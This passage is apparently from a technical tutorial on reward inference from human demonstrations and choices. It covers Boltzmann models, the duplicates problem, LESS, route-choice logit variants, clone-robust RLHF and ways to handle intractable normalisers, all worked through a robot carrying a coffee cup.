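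Better prediction can even make inference worse. Milli and Dragan show this with a small example that also applies to the coffee table. Suppose a careful person makes three trips, two on the wide trajectory and one on the middle, and a hurried person makes six, two on the middle trajectory and four on the direct. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches the careful person's frequencies but swaps the hurried person's, giving the middle trajectory a probability of two thirds and the direct one a third. The nine trips are four times as probable under Model A as under Model B.

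Only the three middle trips leave doubt about who was carrying the cup. With even prior odds, model A gives each person a probability of one half on each of those trips, so it assigns a probability of 0.125 to the correct answers on all three. Model B gives the hurried person a probability of two thirds on each trip, and the hurried person made two of the three, so it assigns the correct answers a probability of 0.148.

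Model B does better here because its error compensates for a bad prior, which ignores that the hurried person made two thirds of all the trips. With a prior of two thirds for the hurried person and one third for the other, model A scores 0.148 and model B 0.128. However, a good prior does not remove the problem when both models are imperfect. A model that misjudges everyone's walking speed in the same way predicts badly, but its error cancels in Bayes' rule and doesn't harm the inference, whereas a smaller error that affects only hurried people does not cancel.

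## Correcting for similar alternatives

When some trajectories have more near-copies than others, the Boltzmann model's likelihoods contain an error that doesn't cancel in Bayes' rule. Each near-copy adds to the normaliser, and it adds more under a reward function that assigns it a high reward than under one that assigns it a low reward.

In a 1960 review of Luce's book on choice, Gérard Debreu illustrated the underlying problem with an example that Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. Someone can listen to a recording of a Debussy quartet or to one of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. They choose Debussy over either Beethoven alone with probability 3/5, and are indifferent between the two Beethovens. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of Debussy against each Beethoven stay at 3 to 2 when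 all three are on offer, so the probability of Debussy drops to 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or 3/7. The listener will then probably hear Beethoven, despite preferring Debussy to either Beethoven recording. It seems more natural for Debussy to keep its 3/5 and the two Beethovens to share the rest, and Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have supported this.

Economists call Luce's axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they call the trouble it causes with near-copies the duplicates problem. Bobu and colleagues apply this problem to movement. If a person can take either of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person has gained no real alternative.

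Real movements always have near-copies, because trajectories vary continuously, but some have many more than others. A path that passes through a narrow gap between two obstacles, or takes a robot arm close to the limit of a joint, has far fewer than a path across open space.

### Choosing an attribute first

The attribute rule of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, treats each option as a bundle of attributes. The person first picks an attribute, then picks an option that has it:

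P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] × [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The desirability of attribute x is w(x), and x′ runs over every attribute that at least one available option has. The intensity s(x, o), usually 0 or 1, is the degree to which option o has attribute x, and o′ runs over all the options.

Suppose a traveller can take a train or one of three buses that differ only in colour. The attribute "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2. With one bus available, the traveller takes it with probability 0.6. With all three available, the probability of going by bus is still 0.6, split evenly at 0.2 per bus, and the probability of taking the train is still 0.4. Under Luce's rule, the train's probability would fall to 2/11, or about 0.18.

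Options can also overlap in part. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, airline r flies to two equally attractive destinations, airline s only to the first and airline t only to the second. A traveller choosing between r and s picks the first destination half the time and then splits evenly between the airlines. The other half of the time, the traveller picks the second destination and has to fly with r. This gives r a probability of 3/4 against s and, by the same reasoning, 3/4 against t. When all three airlines are available, r has a probability of 1/2, whereas Luce's rule, fitted to the two pairs, would give 3/5.

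Gul and colleagues prove that, when the options are varied enough, two conditions characterise the attribute rule. Removing a duplicate must leave the odds among unrelated options unchanged, and a weaker form of independence must hold between sets of options that share no attributes. They also prove that attribute rules can approximate the choices of anyone who maximises a randomly varying reward, so the rule by itself places few limits on behaviour. Its predictions depend on which attributes the person cares about, which Gul and colleagues stress are subjective and must be inferred from observed choices. A robot that has seen only one demonstration can't infer them, so its designer has to choose them.

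### From attributes to features

LESS, short for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections, uses the trajectory's features as its attributes. Bobu and colleagues start with a finite set of trajectories and give each one a single attribute, its whole feature vector φ(ξ), with desirability exp(R). The attribute rule becomes

P(ξ | θ) = [exp(R(ξ; θ)) / Σ exp(R(φ; θ))] × [1 / n(ξ)]

The sum runs over the distinct feature vectors, and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories with the same features as ξ. If every trajectory has different features, the model is identical to the Boltzmann model. If ten trajectories share the same features, each gets a tenth of the probability assigned to that feature vector.

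Exact matches are rare among continuous movements, so the next step replaces the count with a sum of similarities:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ; θ)) / D(ξ), where D(ξ) = Σ s(φ(ξ), ξ′)

s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The sum in D(ξ) runs over all available trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and becomes an integral when trajectories are continuous. The similarity s is largest for identical features and falls as the distance between features grows. The bandwidth σ sets how far the neighbourhood of ξ extends, and D(ξ) measures how crowded that neighbourhood is.

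LESS measures distances between alternatives, whereas a distance likelihood measures distance from the best trajectory. If someone bumps the careful person's elbow and the cup swings towards the laptop, LESS still bases the probability on the loss of reward, with an adjustment for crowding. The learner doesn't have to plan a best trajectory for each θ, and it can calculate D(ξ) once because D(ξ) doesn't depend on θ. For the same reason, the crowding around the observed trajectory multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule, so LESS changes what the robot infers only through the normaliser.

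The effect is easiest to see with a bandwidth that takes in many trajectories but is narrow compared with the scale on which reward and crowding vary. D(ξ) is then proportional to ρ(φ), the number of trajectories per unit of feature space at φ. Adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories with features near φ gives

Boltzmann: ρ(φ) × exp(R(φ; θ)), divided by a normaliser

LESS: ρ(φ) × exp(R(φ; θ)) / ρ(φ) = exp(R(φ; θ)), divided by a normaliser

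LESS is thus a Boltzmann model that starts from a uniform distribution over feature values, rather than over trajectories as in the usual model. If ten times as many paths pass the laptop at 30 cm as at 50 cm, a person who doesn't care about clearance is ten times as likely to pass at 30 cm under the usual model, but equally likely to choose either distance under LESS.

Whether a distribution is even over feature values depends on how the designer writes the features. Suppose that clearance is the only feature, that it ranges from 10 to 50 cm, and that the person doesn't care about it. LESS gives a 50% probability to a clearance below 30 cm. If the designer records the logarithm of clearance instead, the probability is log 3/log 5, or 68%. LESS replaces much of the Boltzmann model's dependence on which trajectories are in the choice set with dependence on how the features are written.

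Trajectories with identical features always earn the same reward, but similar ones may not. Because LESS uses a softened count, it divides a good trajectory's weight by its crowding even if the neighbours are bad. An experiment by Simonson and Tversky, which Kruis and colleagues describe, suggests that people can do the opposite. When people were offered a nice pen or six dollars, 36% took the pen. When the offer also included a less attractive pen, 46% took the nice one and 2% took the other. If the two pens had a similarity of half the maximum, LESS would predict that the nice pen's share falls to about 27%. The Boltzmann model also gets the result wrong, but it at least leaves the odds between the nice pen and the money unchanged. People may not compare trajectories in the same way as pens.

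### The bandwidth

Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that maximises Σ log D(ξ) over a sample of trajectories. As printed, this rule has no useful maximum, because D(ξ) includes ξ itself, at distance zero, which contributes a term 1/(σ√(2π)) that grows without limit as σ shrinks. The table shows D for two trajectories whose clearances differ by 20 cm.

| σ (cm) | D, counting the trajectory itself | D, leaving it out |
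|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.399 | practically zero |

Leaving out the trajectory itself gives a sensible bandwidth, equal to the 20 cm gap. This also works for larger samples, unless every trajectory has an exact duplicate.

With a finite sample of distinct trajectories, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model both at a bandwidth of zero, where no trajectory has neighbours, and at an infinite bandwidth, where all have the same density. The results that Bobu and colleagues report differ clearly from the Boltzmann model's, so their program presumably either left out each trajectory's comparison with itself or searched only bandwidths above some minimum. Implementations of the printed formula should include one of these changes.

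### Going left or right on a grid

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to choose a path across a small grid. Both models need the person's reward, which nobody knows. Someone might like going left for reasons of their own, for example. To measure how attractive the two sides were, a control group chose between one left-hand and one right-hand path that were mirror images. An experimental group saw the same paths plus two more on the right with the same length and number of turns. Both groups also saw a path through the obstacle, included to catch anyone who hadn't read the instructions.

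Of 80 people recruited online, three failed that check, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the experimental group. In the control group, 47.5% went left, so the odds of left against right were 0.905. For the experimental group, which had three right-hand paths, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, would go left. LESS treats the three paths as one, so it predicts 47.5%, the same as in the control group. In the experiment, 41% of this group went left.

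A chi-square test found a significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction (6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (0.72, p = 0.4). The second result is weak support for LESS because the sample was small. If the true share going left were 41%, a study of 37 people would detect the difference from the predicted 47.5% only about one time in eight. A study would need about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which estimates how far off a prediction could be. It puts the true share within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction and within about 28 of the Boltzmann prediction.

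A likelihood ratio compares the models directly. The observed 41% is 15 people out of 37, so the ratio is

(0.475/0.232)¹⁵ × (0.525/0.768)²² ≈ 11

The data are thus about 11 times as probable under LESS. This figure takes the control group's 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 19 of 40 people. If we instead fit each model's underlying preference for left to both groups, the ratio drops to about 4 to 1, and the difference from the Boltzmann prediction has a p-value of about 0.08. The experiment favours LESS, but more weakly than the published test suggests.

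It also tests only part of LESS. Bobu and colleagues set the crowding by hand, at one for the left-hand path and three for each right-hand path, so the result doesn't test the kernel or the bandwidth. The left-hand path counts as distinct only if the features include which side a path is on. If length were the only feature, all paths of equal length would be duplicates, and LESS would predict 25% going left, just like the Boltzmann model with equal rewards. LESS therefore requires the features people use to group options, including features they have no preference about. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

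*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) continues the search for better models and describes the mismatch between the Boltzmann model and actual behaviour as a bottleneck for human-robot interaction, especially when people and robots collaborate. But no later study appears to have repeated the LESS experiment with more people or with continuous movements.

### Learning too much or too little

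Near-copies can make the same robot overconfident after one trip and too cautious after another. Suppose β = 0.1 and we add nine near-copies of the middle trajectory to the choice set for the coffee table. For the careful person, the middle trajectory is a poor option, and the copies roughly double the normaliser. For the hurried person, it is nearly the best option, and the copies roughly quadruple the normaliser.

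| Observed trip | Odds without copies | Boltzmann odds with nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 11 to 1 for careful | 23 to 1 for careful |
| Middle | 2.9 to 1 for hurried | 1.5 to 1 for hurried |

The robot learns too much from the wide trajectory, which lies in a sparse part of feature space, and too little from the middle one, which lies in a crowded part. With a bandwidth narrow enough to separate the three original trajectories, LESS counts the ten middle trajectories as one and restores the odds in the first column.

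Bobu and colleagues measured how much such distortions matter in a simulated grid with two objects, where a robot had to learn whether a person wanted to stay close to or far from each object. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the Boltzmann model, using eight true rewards and 150 random draws per reward, and analysed each set with both models. The robot assigned more probability to the true reward, and more often ranked it as the most likely, when its model matched the one that had generated the demonstrations.

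Probability theory predicts this pattern on average, so the simulation can't show which model describes people. It does show that a robot learns measurably less accurately when it assumes the wrong model, whether that model is LESS or the Boltzmann formula. The case for using LESS for inference therefore depends on the experiment with 37 people.

Using the model that generated the demonstrations doesn't improve inference for every reward. In one case, the Boltzmann robot did better even though LESS had generated the demonstrations. Two of the demonstrated paths went close to the lower object and lay in a fairly crowded part of feature space, while the others kept away from both objects and lay in a sparse part. The LESS robot split its probability between two rewards, one for avoiding both objects and one for avoiding the upper object and ignoring the lower. The Boltzmann robot gave almost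 no weight to the two paths in the crowded part and assigned a high probability to avoiding both objects, which happened to be the true reward. Bobu and colleagues point out that it would have assigned an equally high probability to the wrong reward if the paths near the lower object had been in the sparse part.

A robot may not know every feature that people use to judge similarity. Bobu and colleagues simulated this by generating demonstrations with two features that the robot's model lacked, the path's average horizontal and vertical position, which affected similarity but not reward. LESS still gave more accurate inferences than the Boltzmann model. They caution that if a missing feature separated all the options completely, a person following LESS would behave like a Boltzmann chooser, and the Boltzmann model could then be the better one for the robot. When the features are in doubt,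 a designer can measure similarity between the trajectories themselves. Bobu and colleagues also tried LESS on real demonstrations with a robot arm, where the results depend heavily on how the learner samples the choice set.

### Overlapping routes

Transport researchers encountered the duplicates problem decades before roboticists did, because routes across a city share roads. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* describes a commuter with three routes of equal duration, two of which are the same except for a short stretch. The Boltzmann model, which economists call multinomial logit, gives each route a probability of one third, but one would expect close to 50% for the distinct route and 25% for each of the other two.

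Nested logit, which Ben-Akiva proposed in 1973, puts similar options in a group, or nest. The random term for each option has one part that the whole nest shares and one part of its own. For the commuter, the probability of the separate route is

P = 1 / (1 + 2^μ)

where μ lies between 0 and 1, and the random terms of the two overlapping routes have a correlation of 1 − μ². At μ = 1 there is no correlation and each route has a third. As μ approaches zero, the separate route's probability approaches one half. The parameter thus covers the range between ignoring duplicates and merging them completely, and researchers can estimate it from choices. In the grid experiment, the three right-hand paths would form a nest, with μ = 1 giving the Boltzmann prediction and μ = 0 the LESS prediction. The observed 41% corresponds to μ of about 0.26.

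Nests suit options that fall into separate groups. City routes rarely fall into such groups, because one route may share its first half with a second route and its last half with a third. Cross-nested logit lets a route belong to several nests, but the modeller still has to define the nests.

Path-size logit avoids nests by multiplying each route's Boltzmann weight by its "size", which is 1 for a route that shares no roads and less for one that does. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses this formula:

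size of route i = Σ (Lₐ / Lᵢ) × (1 / Nₐ)

The sum runs over the roads a on the route, Lₐ is the length of road a, Lᵢ is the length of the route, and Nₐ is the number of routes in the choice set that use road a. If two of the commuter's routes share 80% of their length, each has a size of 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6, and the separate route has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 45%. An earlier correction, C-logit, subtracts a penalty for overlap from the reward. Its inventors offered three versions of the penalty but no guidance on choosing between them, which motivated path-size logit (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2006). *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) calls path-size logit arguably the most commonly used model of route choice.

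LESS has almost the same structure as path-size logit. Both methods multiply the exponential of the reward by a correction that shrinks as an option has more similar alternatives, and neither correction depends on the reward weights when the choice set is fixed. They differ in what counts as similar. If length and mix of roads are the only features, LESS treats two routes that match on both as duplicates even when they run on opposite sides of a city, while path-size logit treats them as fully distinct.

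The right measure of similarity depends on where the randomness comes from. If drivers respond to things the observer can't see, such as roadworks, then routes that share a road also share those influences, so overlap on the map matters. If people first decide what kind of trajectory they want and then take any that fits, similarity of features matters more. In the coffee cup example, a cable across one side of the table would be a reason to group trajectories by side, even when their clearance and length are identical.

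Path-size logit needs a list of routes, but a city has too many routes to list. Tran, Bui and Mai warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) that omitting alternatives can bias the estimates. Recursive logit avoids the list by modelling a choice of road at each junction. According to *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019), recursive logit is equivalent to the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. Both methods have the duplicates problem because their random terms are independent.

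Nested recursive logit relaxes the independence assumption by letting the scale of the noise vary from road to road. In the earlier example with three equal paths, two of which begin on the same road, the driver took the shared road with probability two thirds. If the scale of the noise at the fork is 0.1 instead of 1, because the two branches hardly differ, the fork is worth 0.07 instead of 0.69 and the probability falls to 52%. The driver then takes the separate path with probability 48% and each branch with probability 26%. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that the values in recursive logit come from a system of linear equations, and that nesting makes these equations non-linear and the fitting considerably slower.

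### Near-copies in human comparisons

Developers train language models with reward functions learned from people's choices between responses, usually by fitting a Boltzmann model. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that including near-copies of a response among the options can reverse the ranking such a model learns. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and annotators choose between their answers. GPT-4's answers are generally longer and fuller. If a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's answers and each choice is between one answer from each model, the learned reward correctly ranks GPT-4's higher. If annotators instead choose one of four answers, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the learned reward can rank GPT-3.5's higher, even though the majority's preference is the same.

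Suppose 70% of people want a full answer and choose at random among three of them, while the other 30% choose the only short answer. Each full answer is then chosen about 23% of the time. The Boltzmann model can fit these frequencies only by giving the short answer a higher reward than any full answer, even though most people want a full one. In this simple case, the short answer gets the higher reward whenever fewer than three in four people prefer full answers.

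Showing people two answers at a time prevents that reversal, but near-copies can still distort the ranking when people disagree. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the standard method, which fits one Boltzmann reward to comparisons from many people, with a penalty on large rewards. If the data cover every pair equally, this method ranks options by their average win rate, so the ranking depends on which other options are in the data.

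In an invented example, people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Romance beats art in 55% of comparisons and food in 60%, and art beats food in 68%. Romance ranks first because it wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average, while art wins 56.5%. Adding a near-copy of the food description raises romance's average to 58.3% and art's to 60.3%, because art does especially well against food. Art now ranks first, though nobody's opinion has changed. This can't happen when one Boltzmann model describes everyone and there is plenty of data. No such model fits these figures, because if romance beat art 55% of the time and art beat food 68% of the time, romance would have to beat food 72% of the time, not 60%.

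Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by weighting each option by the fraction of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the option it copies. In one of their examples, an option at the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42 and changes the other options' weights only slightly. In the Paris example, splitting one weight between the two food descriptions would put romance back in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in the learned rewards becomes arbitrarily small if the added copy is close enough, provided that people's rewards vary smoothly across the space and the observed winning rates equal the true ones.

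Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the standard method's top rating from romance to art, while the weighted method's ratings hardly changed. The test shows that the failure can occur outside a constructed proof, but they leave open how often it occurs with human annotators.

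These weights resemble the crowding term in LESS but correct a different problem. LESS changes the model of how one person chooses from a set of options. Procaccia and colleagues instead keep the Boltzmann model for each person and pair, and change how much each comparison counts when the learner combines many people's answers. A robot that learns from several people's comparisons of near-identical trajectories could therefore need the weights even if each person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly.

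Weighting corrects for the copies but not for disagreement among annotators. Suppose half the annotators prefer the first of two answers by 1 unit of reward and the other half prefer the second by 10. The first answer wins about 37% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone preferred the second by 0.55 units, but the divided group's average preference for the second is 4.5 units. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average reward from comparisons of two options, however many comparisons it has.

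## Approximating the normaliser over many trajectories

The coffee table has had only a few possible trajectories so far, so adding up their exponentials was easy. A real arm can carry the cup along infinitely many paths, and the normaliser becomes an integral over all of them:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ′; θ)) dξ′

This integral has a closed form only in special cases, such as a reward that is quadratic in the trajectory. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it as the main computational challenge of the maximum entropy approach. LESS, which divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is, needs a similar integral.

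### Why the normaliser has to stay

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give the example of a robot learning the angle at which to carry a cup. The angle s runs from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and the robot considers two rewards:

Horizontal: R(s) = −5(s + 1)

Vertical: R(s) = −(π/2 − s)

Suppose β = 1 and the person holds the cup exactly horizontal. This angle earns −5 under the horizontal reward, the best possible, and −1.57 under the vertical reward, the worst possible. A robot that compares only the exponentiated rewards favours the vertical reward by 31 to 1. The normalisers are 0.0013 for the horizontal reward and 0.79 for the vertical one, and dividing by them gives odds of 19 to 1 for the horizontal reward. The robot therefore assigns the horizontal reward a probability of 95% with the normaliser and 3% without it. Every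 angle earns more under the vertical reward, so a robot without the normaliser would favour that reward whatever the person did.

The normaliser cancels in Bayes' rule only if it is the same for every θ. Hoegerman and Losey show that it is constant when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weight vector has a fixed length, and the trajectories' feature vectors evenly cover a sphere centred on zero. The coffee table example can't meet the last condition, because path length is always positive.

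When θ is continuous, Bayesian learners often explore it with a Metropolis-Hastings random walk, which proposes a new θ′ near the current θ and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posteriors. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, but as *Bayesian computation for statistical models with intractable normalizing constants* (2008) explains, Z(θ)/Z(θ′) remains. Statisticians call such posteriors doubly intractable, and Park and Haran (2017) compare methods for handling them in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*. With several demonstrations between the same start and goal, the posterior ratio includes a factor of Z(θ)/Z(θ′) for each one, so a 10% error in Z(θ)/Z(θ′) becomes a factor of 3.1 after twelve demonstrations.

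### Adding up every path on a grid

Dynamic programming computes Z exactly on a small grid if the reward is a sum over steps. Let A(s, t) be the total weight of all paths that reach cell s after t moves. It is 1 for the starting cell and 0 elsewhere when t = 0. Each further move updates it:

A(s′, t + 1) = Σ A(s, t) exp(β r(s, a))

The sum runs over every move a that leads from some cell s to s′. If trajectories last exactly T moves, Z is A(goal, T). On a 20 by 20 grid with four moves per cell, there are up to 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) paths of 30 moves, but the recursion needs only about 48,000 additions.

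*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) combines this forward pass with a backward pass that totals the weights of all ways of finishing from each cell. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by Z gives the probability of passing through the cell at that moment. The learner uses these probabilities to compute the expected features for its gradient. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the whole-trajectory model only approximated these probabilities, and that exact values led to better learned rewards.

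Even the coffee table example doesn't quite fit this method, because clearance is the smallest distance over the whole trajectory rather than a sum over steps. The program would need a separate total for each combination of cell and smallest distance so far. A coarse grid also distorts smooth movements, but refining it soon produces too many states. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so ten values for each would give 10¹⁴ states.

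### A quadratic approximation around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the grid by approximating the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic. This is called a Laplace approximation. Suppose the demonstrated path can shift sideways by x. Near x = 0,

R(x) ≈ R(0) + gx − hx²/2

where g is the slope of the reward and h measures how sharply it curves downwards. The exponential of this quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral is known. With β = 1, the likelihood becomes

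P(ξ | θ) ≈ √(h/2π) × exp(−g²/2h)

The exponential is largest when the demonstration is at a peak of the reward, and the square root is larger when the peak is sharper. In the full method, g has one entry for every coordinate of every action, and h is a matrix whose determinant appears under the square root. The reward gap is exactly quadratic for the earlier rewards A and B, one steep and one flat, so the formula gives the same 1.2 to 1 ratio in favour of A as the full normaliser.

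The main error is that the approximation ignores the reward far from the demonstration. If routes to the left and right of the laptop are equally good, it includes only half of Z and doubles the likelihood. Levine and Koltun point out that a local approximation can also help, because a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a poor route. In their navigation test, two earlier methods failed to recover the right behaviour from examples that were only locally optimal, however many examples they had. But when a demonstration is the best overall, the local method can't use that fact.

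The formula also fails if the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward, where h is negative. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that curves downwards and gradually removing it as the weights improve. The features must also be differentiable, and clearance is not differentiable where the closest point jumps from one corner of the laptop to another.

A cruder shortcut replaces Z with the exponential of the best trajectory's reward, which leaves out the square root and produces the unnormalised reward-gap score. For the horizontal cup, it gives a belief of 83% instead of 95%. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the shortcut's error vanishes as β grows if the alternatives form a finite list. With a continuous range of angles, this result fails when the person holds the cup at 15 degrees. The reward gap is then the same under both rewards, so the shortcut gives 50% at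 every β, whereas the correct belief in the horizontal reward approaches 83% as β grows.

### Sampling the alternatives

The simplest sampling method draws a set of trajectories once and sums their exponentiated rewards to approximate Z. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) does this for cars at roundabouts. For each recorded drive, the method generates collision-free paths with the same start and goal, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and adds a range of speeds. The learner reuses these samples for every θ. On held-out drives, the method predicted behaviour more accurately than Levine and Koltun's.

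The answer can depend on which trajectories the robot samples. Suppose the person carrying the coffee takes the middle trajectory, β = 0.1, and the robot initially considers the careful and hurried rewards equally likely. Its sample contains the demonstration and nine other trajectories, each close to either the direct or the wide one. The last column of the table shows the route the robot would take if it planned for its average reward weights.

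| Set | Direct | Middle | Wide | Belief in the careful reward | Robot's own route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 62% | Wide |
| B | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7% | Direct |
| Equal numbers | – | – | – | 25% | Middle |

A careful person would much prefer a wide trajectory to the middle one. Set B contains many wide trajectories, so using it makes a careful person seem very unlikely to have chosen the middle one. Set A contains mostly direct trajectories, which a hurried person would prefer, so using it makes the hurried reward less likely.

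Importance sampling corrects for such imbalances when the learner knows how likely its sampler was to draw each trajectory. If that probability is q(ξ), the estimate from M samples is

Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(β R(ξⱼ; θ)) / q(ξⱼ)

If the sampler draws the direct route 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, dividing by these probabilities gives the three routes equal influence in set A. The belief in the careful reward then returns to 25%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this estimate of Z is unbiased if q is positive for every trajectory. The log likelihood uses the logarithm of this estimate, which is still too low on average. The error is largest for sharply peaked rewards, because a small sample often misses the peak.

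The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(βR), but the learner can't build it in advance because it doesn't know the reward. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approximate it over several rounds. In each round, their robot samples movements from its current controller, uses them to update the reward estimate, and improves the controller under the new estimate, so more of the next samples fall where the estimated reward is high. The paper also shows that leaving out the division by q, as some earlier methods did, gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good rewards.

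They also had to add the demonstrations to the samples when using small batches. If the person takes the wide trajectory and the sample contains only direct and middle ones, the learner can keep raising the weight on clearance. The demonstration's reward then rises faster than any reward in the sample, so the estimated likelihood grows without limit.

Wu and colleagues instead handle uneven samples by dividing feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. This makes sets A and B agree, but it also changes the model. Importance sampling estimates the ordinary Boltzmann normaliser, whereas equal bins give every region of feature space the same weight, much as LESS does.

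### The robot-arm study

Bobu and colleagues tested how much the choice of samples matters with a real seven-joint robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a mug, keeping the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in the third. In each task, the robot used three features: the distance named in the instructions, one of the other two distances, and efficiency. For each demonstration, it inferred the feature weights with ten different sets of trajectories at each set size of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000.

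Bobu and colleagues then compared the ten posteriors for each size using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 and 100 samples (p < 0.001 for each), but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. LESS was also more consistent overall on the table task. On the task involving the person's body, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 samples, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

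In the coffee example, LESS can reduce the effect of uneven sampling. If the bandwidth is narrow enough to separate the three routes, LESS counts each cluster once and gives a belief of 25% with either set A or set B.

The advantage reversed when Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve demonstrations for a task. The Boltzmann model was more consistent on the laptop task with the smallest sample sets, and both models' posteriors came close to full agreement as the sets grew. They attribute the reversal to demonstrations in sparse parts of feature space, which influence the Boltzmann posterior most. A single demonstration may fall in a sparse region with one sample set and a crowded region with another. With twelve demonstrations, at least one is likely to fall in a sparse region with each sample set, and the posterior stays stable if those demonstrations support the same reward.

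Consistent posteriors can still be wrong. A robot that ignored the demonstrations would return its prior every time and score perfectly on this measure. Posteriors can also agree on a wrong answer when the sampler misses alternatives. If it never finds the wide route, every set contains the demonstration and nine direct trajectories. The Boltzmann model then gives the careful reward a probability of 92% every time, and LESS gives it 72%, although the probability with all three routes included is 25%. Bobu and colleagues didn't know their participants' true weights, so their study can't show which model learned more accurately.

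### Cancelling the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey could measure accuracy because they told participants which reward to teach. They also adapted a method from statistics, Double Metropolis-Hastings, that cancels the normaliser instead of estimating it. Each step of the random walk works as follows:

1. Propose a new θ′ near the current θ.
2. Generate an artificial trajectory ξ′ from the Boltzmann model for θ′. A second random walk does this, starting from a demonstration and making small changes.
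3. Accept θ′ with a probability equal to the ratio below, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one.

For one demonstration ξ and a uniform prior, the ratio is

exp(β[R(ξ; θ′) − R(ξ′; θ′)]) / exp(β[R(ξ; θ) − R(ξ′; θ)])

The ordinary ratio contains Z(θ)/Z(θ′). Multiplying it by P(ξ′ | θ)/P(ξ′ | θ′) introduces Z(θ′)/Z(θ), so the normalisers cancel. In effect, the robot compares how well θ′ explains the person's trajectory with how well it explains a trajectory typical of θ′.

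For example, suppose the person holds the cup horizontally, the current θ is the horizontal reward and the proposed θ is the vertical reward. If the artificial trajectory has an angle of 1 radian, the ratio is exp(−1)/exp(5), or 0.0025, and the robot almost always rejects the proposal. Without the normaliser, the ratio would be 31 and the robot would always accept it.

The method still has two sources of error. If the second random walk is too short, the artificial trajectory stays close to the demonstration and may never reach the other side of the laptop. The published algorithm also reuses one artificial trajectory for all the demonstrations. This cancels the normalisers, but the method samples from the correct posterior only when there is a single demonstration. With several demonstrations, the robot should generate a separate artificial trajectory for each one.

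Hoegerman and Losey compared four learners on simulated tasks in which a robot pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee. One learner ignored the normaliser, one averaged over uniform samples, one used the best trajectory, and one used Double Metropolis-Hastings. They simulated 100 people per task, each giving three demonstrations, with β set to 5 or 25. Double Metropolis-Hastings estimated the weights most accurately in every task at both values of β, and the learner that ignored the normaliser was the least accurate. On the cup example, Double Metropolis-Hastings took about 20% longer than the sampling and best-trajectory methods. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so these results compare ways of handling the normaliser but don't test whether real people follow that model.

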